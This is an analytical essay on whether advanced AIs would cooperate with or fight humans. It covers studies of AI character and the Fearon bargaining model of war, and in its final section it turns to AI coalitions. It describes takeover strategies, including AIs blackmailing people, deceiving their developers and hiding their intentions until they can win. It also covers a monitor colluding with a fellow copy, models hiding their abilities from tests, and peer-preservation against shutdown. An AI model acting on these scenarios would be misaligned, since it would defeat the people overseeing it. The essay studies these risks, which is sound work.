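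Countries also differ enormously in trust. *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (Knack and Keefer, 1997) compared 29 market economies using a survey question about whether most people can be trusted. About 60% of Norwegians said yes, compared with fewer than 10% of Brazilians. Growth was about 0.8 points a year faster where 10 percentage points more of the population said yes, though this is only a correlation, and prosperity may itself make people more trusting. Brazil has bakers, banks and courts, so an economy can work with far less trust than Norway's, but distrust leads to spending on guards and locks and to lost business. The survey doesn't show that Brazil is anything like Byrnes's case, because a Brazilian who distrusts strangers may be perfectly honest.

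The closest human evidence on agents without a conscience is research on psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and lack of remorse. Kiehl and Hoffman, in *The Criminal Psychopath* (2011), report that psychopaths make up about 1% of men but 15% to 25% of male prisoners in North America, and estimate that their crimes cost the United States $460 billion a year. If the cost rose in proportion to their number, psychopaths' crimes in a US population that was 90% psychopathic would cost about $41 trillion a year, more than the American economy produces.

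That figure is not a forecast for AIs, because psychopaths are often impulsive as well as callous, which is partly why so many of them are in prison. A calculating AI would commit fewer stupid crimes, as Barnett argues, but the crimes it did commit would be harder to detect. Byrnes describes a former boss, who became head of research at a major American university, as a high-functioning sociopath. People like that are a closer match for the AIs Byrnes has in mind, and nobody has a good estimate of how much harm such people do.

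Barnett doubts that conscience is as fundamental as Byrnes thinks. He argues that humans adopted property rights and contract law because they worked, and only later came to feel strongly about them. He thinks rational AIs with the same coordination problems should develop similar motives. When cheating works, people imitate it, as students have done with ChatGPT, until schools change the rules.

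The student example supports Byrnes's view as much as Barnett's. Many ordinary students cheated once it became easy, but schools can repair the damage because teachers and many students still want honest exams. Purely self-interested agents would have no such attachment to honesty. Incentives alone could probably sustain everyday trade, because it leaves frequent records and allows punishment. They are much less likely to keep enforcers honest or prevent rare crimes with enormous gains, so the danger from AIs depends a good deal on whether they would have something like a conscience.

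### Whether AIs would have human-like concern

Byrnes attributes human decency largely to what he calls "Approval Reward". In his theory, part of the brain makes us feel good when other people think well of us and bad when they think badly of us. The effect extends to situations where nobody else is present, and becomes pride in being honest or kind. He describes the brain circuit behind Approval Reward as a hypothesis.

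An AI trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, would have no social drives unless programmers built them in. If they rewarded a robot for following rules, Byrnes expects that it would learn to want people to notice it following rules. It also wouldn't become decent by watching decent people. An agent without social drives that sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but this doesn't make it want to be fair. Byrnes therefore expects that future artificial general intelligences won't follow norms for their own sake.

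Language models are different because they learn first from human writing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it then writes by outputting its predictions. It learns human habits along with human knowledge, including the habit of being nice without planning a betrayal. Byrnes accepts that this mostly describes current models. He illustrates the importance of pretraining with invented probabilities that a model would produce a difficult mathematical proof: 10^-50 for an untrained model, 0.1% for a pretrained one, and 30% for one that had also gone through reinforcement learning. With these numbers, pretraining would account for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten in the improvement.

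Later training may still undo part of what a model inherits. Human raters can't tell lasting kindness from kindness that will end when betrayal becomes advantageous, so rewarding nice replies encourages both. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then rewards success by any means, including cheating. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes suggests that developers may be making models more competent in ways that worsen their character, and does not know whether better training could avoid this entirely.

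*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it also began to express a desire to harm humans, but the same training did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code. The model seems to have learned from the secret sabotage that the character it was simulating was malicious.

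If this account is right, AIs could acquire something like a conscience from human text, and they could acquire human vices too. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They are unsure how complete the account is, since a model might have goals that don't belong to the assistant character.

A population of AIs would probably also vary less than a human one. Each person's character develops separately, and about 1% of people turn out callous. If billions of AIs ran on a few companies' models, one bad training run could give a large fraction of them the same character at once. The share of self-interested agents might then go from close to zero one year to a third the next.

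Developers have some control over an AI's character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AIs behaving well, the figure fell to 9%. Documents about AIs behaving badly raised it only to 51%. After further training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour still chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, at 9% against 34%.

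This is good evidence that a model's training text affects its predictions of how an AI will behave. It is weaker evidence about conscience, because the model gives up nothing by choosing the right answer. The later training also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is the kind of training that worries Byrnes most.

Two other studies found that reinforcement learning can weaken values a model learned earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers taught a model compassion for animals, then rewarded it for helpfulness or for good code. Its compassion declined in both cases, though the value may have been suppressed rather than destroyed. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model had learned to favour cheese and the United States. After reinforcement learning that did not reward the opposite preferences, it still favoured cheese at least 90% of the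 time, but its preference for America fell to between 19% and 89%, depending on the training. Nobody has shown whether concern for humans would last like the preference for cheese or weaken like the preference for America. Reward based on human judgements at least gives a model some reason to keep treating humans well, whereas it gave the model in *Helpfulness Hurts* no such reason to care about animals.

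Byrnes thinks the debate about language models will become irrelevant, because he doesn't expect them to reach general intelligence. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know. He thinks any AI that goes further must search for actions that achieve its goals, and that such a search produces ruthless behaviour by default. He asks readers to imagine millions of language models shut in a box for thousands of years. To build a civilisation there, he argues, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep, and the influence of human text would fade as they came to rely on that process.

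A commenter on the essay pointed out that humans pursued goals and built a civilisation without becoming ruthless, because they kept their social instincts. A model that had learned those instincts by imitation might keep them too. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) questions how new the next kind of AI would have to be, since it will very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning. The important question for conscience is whether it would still learn first from human writing. AI systems have also found mathematical proofs that no human text contained, which casts some doubt on Byrnes's forecast. Either imitation can achieve more than he thought, or current systems already rely more on goal-directed search, in which case his warning applies sooner.

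His forecast is about superintelligence, however. The nearest candidates for slightly superhuman AI are models trained on human text, which are more likely to have some human-like concern than the agents in his argument. Competition could still reduce that concern. Byrnes expects companies to prefer determined, rule-bending AIs, because an AI that is too accommodating would do badly working alone among people trying to trick it.

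Even a real conscience might depend on a little fear of being caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes presents an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him, and argues that an AI so powerful that being caught was unthinkable would have nothing to hold it back. The optimist answers that Byrnes worries about dishonesty even when the other person wouldn't mind, and will happily annoy people if he is sure he is right, so he is protecting his pride in being honest. Byrnes concludes that decency can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

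An AI slightly smarter than humans would have only a modest advantage over them. It could still expect other AIs, and sometimes humans, to catch it, so even the pessimist's kind of conscience, the fear of being caught, might restrain it. That fear would be least reliable where an AI had learned from experience that nobody was checking.

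## When bargaining between humans and AIs would end in war

Courts and police can restrain a self-interested AI only while they are stronger than it is. In Barnett's scenarios, AIs hold 90% of all power, so if enough of them acted together, no court could enforce a bargain between them and humans. The two sides would be like rival states, which have no government above them. Barnett thought this could go very badly if the AIs were warlike. Research on war between states suggests it could go badly even if they weren't, because states that would much prefer peace sometimes fight.

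### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides want. If two states could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders don't always do this.

Suppose humans and AIs are in dispute over something worth 100, such as control of the electricity supply. If they fight, the AIs have a 0.6 chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. The value of fighting is then:

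AIs: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Humans: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

The AIs do better by accepting any share above 50 than by fighting. Humans do better if they keep more than 30, which means giving the AIs less than 70. So any deal that gives the AIs between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war. Fearon calls this set of deals the bargaining range. Its width is 20, the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

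Making the AIs stronger shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If both sides knew that the AIs had a 0.8 chance of winning, the range would run from 70 to 90. Humans would get less, but neither side would have a reason to fight. An imbalance of power therefore doesn't explain war by itself.

The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling, which Fearon thinks is true of most leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. It also assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. Some things can't be divided, such as a throne, but Fearon points out that the loser could accept money or a concession on some other issue, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of trust, because two sides could toss a coin for the throne, but nothing would stop the loser from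 fighting anyway.

Rational parties can still end up at war in two ways. One side may know something about its own strength or determination that it can't credibly reveal. Or a deal may suit both sides, but one of them can't be trusted to keep it later, which is called a commitment problem.

### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides have different estimates of the AIs' chance of winning. In the table, the stakes and costs are the same as before.

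| AIs' estimate of their chance | Humans' estimate of the AIs' chance | Least the AIs will accept | Most humans will give | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 60 | 70 | 60 to 70 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 80 | 70 | None |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50 | 10 | None |

In the third row, the AIs are too confident and demand at least 80, which is more than humans will concede. In the fourth, humans are certain they would win and offer so little that realistic AIs would rather fight. With these costs, no deal is possible once optimism puts the two sides' estimates more than 0.2 apart.

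In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. The paper, partly inspired by a comment thread between Barnett and the computer engineer Wei Dai, considers AIs that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours.

States can usually make a rough estimate of a rival's strength from its army, weapons and past wars. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning one. Such a war might consist largely of attacks on computer networks, and a biological weapon that killed millions of people might not harm an AI. AIs also make decisions much faster than people, by processes that humans understand poorly, and may behave differently in a real conflict than in tests.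 This problem may be getting worse, since Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

These are good reasons to think the outcome would be hard to predict, but both sides can be uncertain without disagreeing. If neither had any idea who would win, they could still divide the 100 equally. Goldstein recognises this and adds that AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Humans may also be overconfident, because people who think of AIs as docile tools won't take seriously the possibility of losing to them or even having to bargain with them.

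Fearon would not count either of these as a fully rational cause of war. Two perfectly rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. They can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't and has a reason not to share it.

Suppose humans know that the AIs are either strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and consider the two equally likely. The AIs know which they are. Strong AIs will refuse any offer below 80 of the 100 units at stake, while weak ones will accept anything above 20.

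If humans offer 81, they avoid war and keep 19. If they offer 21, weak AIs accept and humans keep 79, but strong AIs fight, which leaves humans with an expected value of 0. With a 50% chance that the AIs are strong, the low offer is worth 39.5 to humans on average, about twice as much as the high offer. Rational humans would therefore make the low offer and accept a 50% risk of war. Strong AIs could announce their strength, but weak AIs would make the same announcement to get 81.

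In their survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) show that when neither side knows the other's strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if both sides can sign a binding treaty. If both sides know the balance of power and are unsure only of each other's cost of fighting, a mediator can propose dividing the stakes in proportion to strength, and both will accept.

One side may also be unable to prove its strength without losing some of it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russian leaders badly underestimated Japan's military. According to Fearon, they would not have believed Japan if it had simply said it was stronger than they thought, and Japan might have spoiled its plan for winning by explaining it. An AI that could shut down a power grid would have the same problem, since humans would fix the weakness as soon as the AI demonstrated the attack.

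Humans can run copies of an AI through thousands of tests to learn what it can do. Russia lacked this advantage because a state can't experiment on a rival's army. But the tests would be less useful if the AI recognised them and hid its abilities.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

Even if the two sides agree exactly on each side's chance of winning, they may fight because those chances are about to change. Suppose they divide 100 in each of ten periods, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The AIs' chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.95 in every later period. A war still leaves each side 10 worse off.

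If humans fight immediately, they can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If they wait, they can receive at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, 900 is left, and the AIs could expect 0.95 × 900 − 10 = 845 from a war, so they won't accept less. That leaves at most 55 for humans, for a total of 155, so humans do much better by attacking at once.

Both sides would do better under a deal that gave humans 40 in every period than by fighting immediately. Under the deal, humans would end up with 400 and the AIs with 600, whereas an immediate war would be worth 390 to humans and 590 to the AIs. But from the second period on, the AIs would get 540 by keeping to the deal and could expect 845 by fighting. They would therefore demand new terms, and humans can foresee this. Even if the AIs promised sincerely to keep the deal, they have no way to bind themselves to it.

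Fearon stresses that a declining side may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders were willing to risk a war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing more powerful, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. He thinks fear of decline usually leads to war only in combination with other causes.

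In the example, quite a small power shift is enough to cause war. If the AIs' chance rose only to 0.7, humans could get at most 380 by waiting, which is still less than 390. The outcome depends on how much of the change comes at once. The next table spreads the rise to 0.95 over four steps and shows the smallest shares that would keep humans from fighting.

| Period | AIs' chance of winning | Value to humans of fighting now | Share that keeps the peace |
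|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 390 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 296 | 98 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 198 | 96 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 102 | 82 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.95 | 20, falling to 5 | 5 in each period |
| 9 and 10 | 0.95 | 0 or less | 0 |

The humans' shares add up to 390, which is what they could expect from fighting at the start, and the AIs get 610 instead of 590. Peace is possible here because the AIs can compensate humans for each small gain in AI strength out of what is available at the time. When the whole shift comes at once, the AIs would have to give humans at least 355 in the first period, when there is only 100 to divide.

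But this peace is bleak, because humans receive nearly everything while they are still strong and almost nothing after the fourth period. If each period lasted a decade, a person of 60 might be very comfortable for life, while a child would grow old with almost nothing. This result follows from assuming that strength alone decides who gets what. AIs that cared about humans, or kept old promises on principle, might leave them much more.

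Bargaining can fail when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. The refusal led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in an AI's off-switch. AIs weaken themselves in every later dispute if they agree to let humans switch them off, and humans weaken themselves if they give up the switch. Granting AIs even a limited right to improve themselves raises a similar problem, since it gives them some additional power.

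Still, Fearon finds that such disputes lead to war only if the smallest possible concession changes the balance of power a great deal. Control of an off-switch could be divided. Humans might give up control of a few data centres, keep the rest, and wait to see what happened. Baliga and Sjöström likewise find that a series of short-term deals can keep the peace if strength rises smoothly with wealth.

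### How long the human-level stage would last

Goldstein expects AIs' power to grow quickly and unevenly, because AIs improve as companies spend more on training them, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors. This growth makes preventive war more likely, but only for a while. Once AIs were overwhelmingly stronger than humans, they would lose almost nothing by fighting and would have little reason to bargain. The paper compares humans in that position to ants. The bargaining model therefore applies to a middle range of power, and one objection is that AIs may pass through this range too fast for the model to matter.

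The best recent evidence on the speed of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

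METR's central measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Cotra explains why, if AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be raising researchers' productivity by much more. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter about equally in this research, AI must be making researchers four to nine times as productive. As they use up the easy ideas, they need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra roughly estimates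 a tenfold gain, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects the acceleration to continue. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

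How long the stage would last depends more on what happens after that. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence within about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as the scenario implied. At that rate, the transition would take about a year and a half.

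In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, is less convinced that progress will keep accelerating. Anthropic's models improved faster even though its training compute did not grow any faster, so extra research labour clearly helps. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the acceleration to several times today's pace, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". METR found no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic had removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the published report.

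The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but it creates the same problem Japan faced in 1904, because the people who know most about how fast AI is gaining strength have good reasons not to tell everyone else. Governments trying to judge the balance of power between humans and AIs would have to rely on estimates they couldn't check.

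The human-level stage may therefore last anywhere from several months to several years. Faster research would not immediately give AIs a better chance of winning a war, because that also depends on who controls the weapons, factories and power stations. But bargaining takes time too, and governments often need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. If the AIs' chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.95 during the negotiations, the situation would resemble the sudden shift, in which humans do better to fight at once. A decade of steady change would look more like the four small steps. Fearon's model therefore still applies if the stage is short, but humans would have less time to bargain and a stronger reason to attack while they still can.

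### Whether a war would stay limited

Enemies at war usually limit what they attack. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States fought each other without attacking each other's territory. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would find such restraint harder, and illustrates the problem with a simple game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The first number in each cell is the payoff to humans.

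| | AIs fight a limited war | AIs fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does best if both hold back. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so restraint is worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Enemies who can't negotiate may still come to expect restraint from each other by relying on a focal point, an obvious line that each side expects the other to recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling gave coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons as examples.

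Many limits on warfare protect something both sides have. One army spares the other's cities partly so that its own will be spared. AIs might have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and their data centres might stand in the middle of human cities, where humans could not destroy them without killing their own people. There is also no agreed way to compare attacks on AIs' hardware with attacks on human bodies.

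The lack of focal points worries Goldstein more than it would worry Fearon, who thinks that two parties with only a coordination problem could solve it by talking. Language models were also trained on texts about the Geneva Conventions and the taboo on nuclear weapons, so they would recognise the usual limits on war. But recognising a limit doesn't give them a reason to respect it when humans have nothing similar to spare in return. Missing focal points mainly explain why a war would get worse, not why it would begin.

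### What would make peace easier

To make war less likely, Goldstein proposes better tests, war games and research into how models work, which would help both sides estimate their strength. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities, and on AIs improving other AIs, would slow the power shift. Governments could create focal points by keeping civilian AIs separate from military ones, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to bargain over.

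More trade would also help, because both sides would then lose more in a war. Legal rights for AIs could encourage that trade. Suppose lost trade raised the cost of war to each side from 10 to 30. AIs that overestimated their chance of winning at 0.9 would then accept 60, and humans who put the AIs' chance at 0.6 would give up to 90. The two sides could settle on anything between 60 and 90, even though the same disagreement caused a war when the cost was 10.

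Trade does much less to prevent a war over a sudden power shift. In the ten-period example, each side's losses from war would have to exceed 127 before humans could do better by waiting, even if the AIs later gave them the best possible terms. Limiting the speed of the shift helps more. The AIs might even agree to this, because, as Fearon points out, a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength if that prevents an attack on it.

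Some of the remedies work against each other. Goldstein would like AIs to feel loyal to existing countries and to have many different designs, so that they find it hard to act together. An AI state in Antarctica would undermine both aims by giving them their own government and a common cause. They could also use it as a base for growing stronger. Democratic institutions might help, since democracies very rarely fight one another, but all the evidence for this comes from democracies with human voters. If AIs could vote in an existing democracy and outnumbered humans nine to one, they could win every election and take power without a war.

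### Whether there would be two sides

The model treats each side as a single party with one set of interests. Fearon makes this assumption openly, and accepts that many wars happen because leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer. It is an even bigger assumption for humans and AIs, because eight billion humans live in about 200 countries that distrust one another, and the AIs might work for those countries and for rival companies. A war between two alliances, each made up of humans and their AIs, could easily be more likely than a war between humans and AIs.

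Goldstein replies that AIs wouldn't need a government to fight. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised guerrillas can do serious damage. AIs could begin with something like a strike, then pool money, protect one another and eventually collect taxes. The reply shows that AIs would not have to be completely united, though how easily they would come to act as one party is a separate question.

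If humans and AIs are each divided among themselves, some wars are less likely, but some bargains are harder to keep. When no human or AI can speak for everyone on its side, a treaty with one group doesn't bind the rest. One government might keep an agreement not to shut down certain AIs while another destroys them. But the commitment problem is much smaller in a country with working courts, which can force both parties to keep their promises. An individual human and an individual AI who quarrel there are therefore in a much better position than the two sides in Fearon's model. The danger rises as groups of AIs become strong enough to ignore the courts, or if governments stop enforcing bargains in the AIs' favour.

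### Attacking out of fear

The advantage of a surprise attack can also make a bargain impossible. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning is 0.75 if they attack first but only 0.45 if humans do. The AIs then need at least 65 to prefer peace to a surprise attack. Humans would have a 0.55 chance of winning if they struck first, so they need at least 45. The two sides need 110 in total, but there is only 100 to divide.

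Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders greatly exaggerated this advantage in 1914, yet they had been living at peace for years with the same weapons. More often, the advantage narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems harder to solve. It might be larger in a conflict with AIs, since a successful cyberattack could disable the other side's defences within minutes, and humans would have little time to find out whether a warning was false.

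Fear can lead to war even if almost everyone wants peace. Baliga and Sjöström describe how this happens in a "Hobbesian trap". Suppose a few of the possible opponents would attack no matter what. Someone who can't tell which opponents these are, and who has little to lose from fighting, may attack first to be safe. Others who are more reluctant then have to worry about frightened opponents as well as aggressive ones, so some of them attack too. Under certain conditions, the fear spreads until everyone fights.

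Humans could start such a war as easily as AIs could. They might know that most AIs were harmless but be unable to identify the exceptions, and shut down millions of them as a precaution. AIs that expected this would have a reason to act first, even if they had no other quarrel with humans. Goldstein also notes that governments have sometimes started wars to distract people from problems at home. Political leaders might target AIs for the same reason, since AIs that had taken people's jobs would be easy to blame.

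AIs could also be the side that fears decline. If developers were about to replace them, or had found a much better way to control them, they would have a reason to fight before their chance of winning fell. But if AI keeps improving quickly, humans are more likely to be the declining side and so have the stronger reason to start a war. Even AIs that are not at all warlike could therefore end up in a war, and humans might well be the ones who start it.

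## Whether AIs would form a coalition against humans

AIs would have to act together at least loosely to fight a war against humans. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes they would cooperate and concludes that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity by numbers alone. His critics mostly dispute the assumption that AIs would cooperate.

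### How many AIs there could be

Training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it for a year, so the computers that trained it can then run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates how many, using figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He measures computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetical operations, and assumes that around 2036 somebody trains the first AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely.

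1. Training the AI takes about 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. The computation that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 300 million years of work.

If training took a year, the same computers could run 300 million copies at once. If training took only three months, the computers would have to be four times as powerful and could run about 1.3 billion copies. Even the lower number is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow quickly, because the AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

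Epoch AI has since made estimates from real hardware. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) starts from the output of GPT-5, which it puts at about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by this measure OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a human programmer does in a day, which reduces the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two methods gives 7 million.

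Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many AI chips the whole industry could make from 2025 to 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on leading models at the same time. Because agents can work through nights and weekends, each one works about as many hours as four full-time employees.

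| Estimate | What it counts | Equivalent in full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | Copies of the first human-level AI, on the computers that trained it | 300 million |
| Epoch AI, for 2025 | OpenAI's models | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye, leading models | All AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 | 140 to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | The same chips | 8 billion |

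Karnofsky's 300 million falls within Li and Bye's range for leading models, about nine years before his date. But the two figures measure different things. Li and Bye count working hours, and current agents still can't do many of the jobs people do. Karnofsky's copies also all run on one developer's computers, while the chips in Li and Bye's estimate will belong to many companies.

Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the number of agents the world's chips could run rose much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. If the number of agents kept growing at that rate after 2027, leading models could work as many hours as 72 billion full-time workers, the number of AIs in Barnett's first scenario, within another three or four years. Running models faster could add to this capacity. *Counting AGIs* opens with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive,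 Dario Amodei, that the hardware used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Such a population would be vulnerable because humans could switch off its computers. Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first look for a safe "headquarters", with servers and factories that humans couldn't easily shut down. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property for them, or make a deal with a government. They might also trick the company that runs them into thinking its servers were doing ordinary work. They would mostly behave themselves until they had a real chance of winning. Karnofsky acknowledges that all of this is speculative, and most of it requires a very large number of AIs to keep a secret from people who are using other AIs to look for it.

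### What would unite AIs and what would divide them

Karnofsky considers the objection that no AI could dominate if many companies and governments had their own AIs. He answers that this balance of power would not help humans if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because only the total strength of each side would then matter.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the argument assumes the AIs would want to act together against humans, would be willing to take the risk, and could trust one another.

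According to Carlsmith, AIs might want to cooperate because they have the same long-term goals, or because they have different goals but make a deal that suits each of them. Copies of one model are the most likely to share goals, and AIs from different companies may be alike if the companies train them in similar ways. But identical copies can still have conflicting interests. If a model wants power for itself, each copy may want power for itself, not for the others, just as clones of a selfish person would each want the same house for themselves. Barnett makes the same point, and adds that developers train many separate models and then adapt each one for different uses, which should make AIs more varied.

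Similar training is dangerous even without selfless copies, because it may make different AIs misaligned in the same way. Suppose a takeover needed the AIs of three companies, and each company had a 20% chance of producing a misaligned model. If those chances were independent, all three would be misaligned 0.8% of the time. If the companies used the same methods and made the same mistakes, all three could be misaligned up to 20% of the time.

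AIs with no legal rights would share a grievance, whatever they were trained to do, and that could unite them. Barnett accepts that this is a significant problem, and would remove the grievance by bringing AIs into the legal system. This would be harder if AIs came to own almost everything within a few years. If they had no votes, governments would be tempted to take the property back, but giving billions of AIs the vote would mean abandoning the rule of one person, one vote. Barnett agreed that such a fast change of power is a real difficulty, and found it a much stronger reason to expect violence than the other arguments he had heard.

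Kulveit mainly doubts that AIs could trust each other enough to conspire. Karnofsky mentions that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, but Kulveit suggests that a human could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans. If AIs learned to trust each other by examining each other's inner workings, their owners could use the same methods to check for disloyalty. He thinks almost anything that made it easier for AIs to conspire would also make it easier for humans to oversee them. He expects companies to use AIs for most of this oversight, and expects it to work quite well.

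Karnofsky replied that Kulveit was assuming powerful techniques for keeping AIs loyal, which many researchers doubt will exist. He added that his essay was only about whether AIs could win if they tried. Kulveit answered that his argument did not need such techniques to be powerful, only a link between how hard it is for AIs to trust one another and how hard it is for humans to trust AIs. Stories of AI takeover often treat the two as unrelated.

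The link is weakest where AIs can cooperate without sending any messages. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that monitors another and approves behaviour it can see is dangerous. The two need no agreement if each can predict what the other will do, which copies of the same model should be unusually good at. Humans could test for this by showing the monitor fake misconduct and checking whether it reports it, but a monitor that recognised the test might report the fake misconduct and still let real misconduct through. Some models have already disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, which researchers call peer-preservation.

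Copying also changes the risk of betrayal. Suppose 300 AIs join a conspiracy and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 95%. If they are copies that would all make the same decision, the chance could be as low as 1%. A conspiracy among many different models would therefore be fragile, especially if humans rewarded informers well, but one among copies might be very stable.

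Even loyal copies would have trouble running a large operation. Some writers expect AIs to coordinate almost perfectly because each could reason that the others will choose as it does. Barnett disagrees because he thinks large organisations struggle mainly to share information and combine their members' work efficiently, which gets harder as they grow. He expects AIs to get better at this gradually, so people would see power becoming concentrated and have time to respond. One critic pointed out that people have seen climate change coming for decades without stopping it.

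Barnett also notes that among people, companies and countries, one party hardly ever holds more than 80% of the total power. If AIs are like companies, a single dominant bloc would be very unusual. But if they are better compared to species, one group could dominate, as humans hold nearly all the power among species. Barnett's comparison fits AIs better as long as they have different owners and compete for customers. The hardware outside the leading companies makes that more likely, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI.

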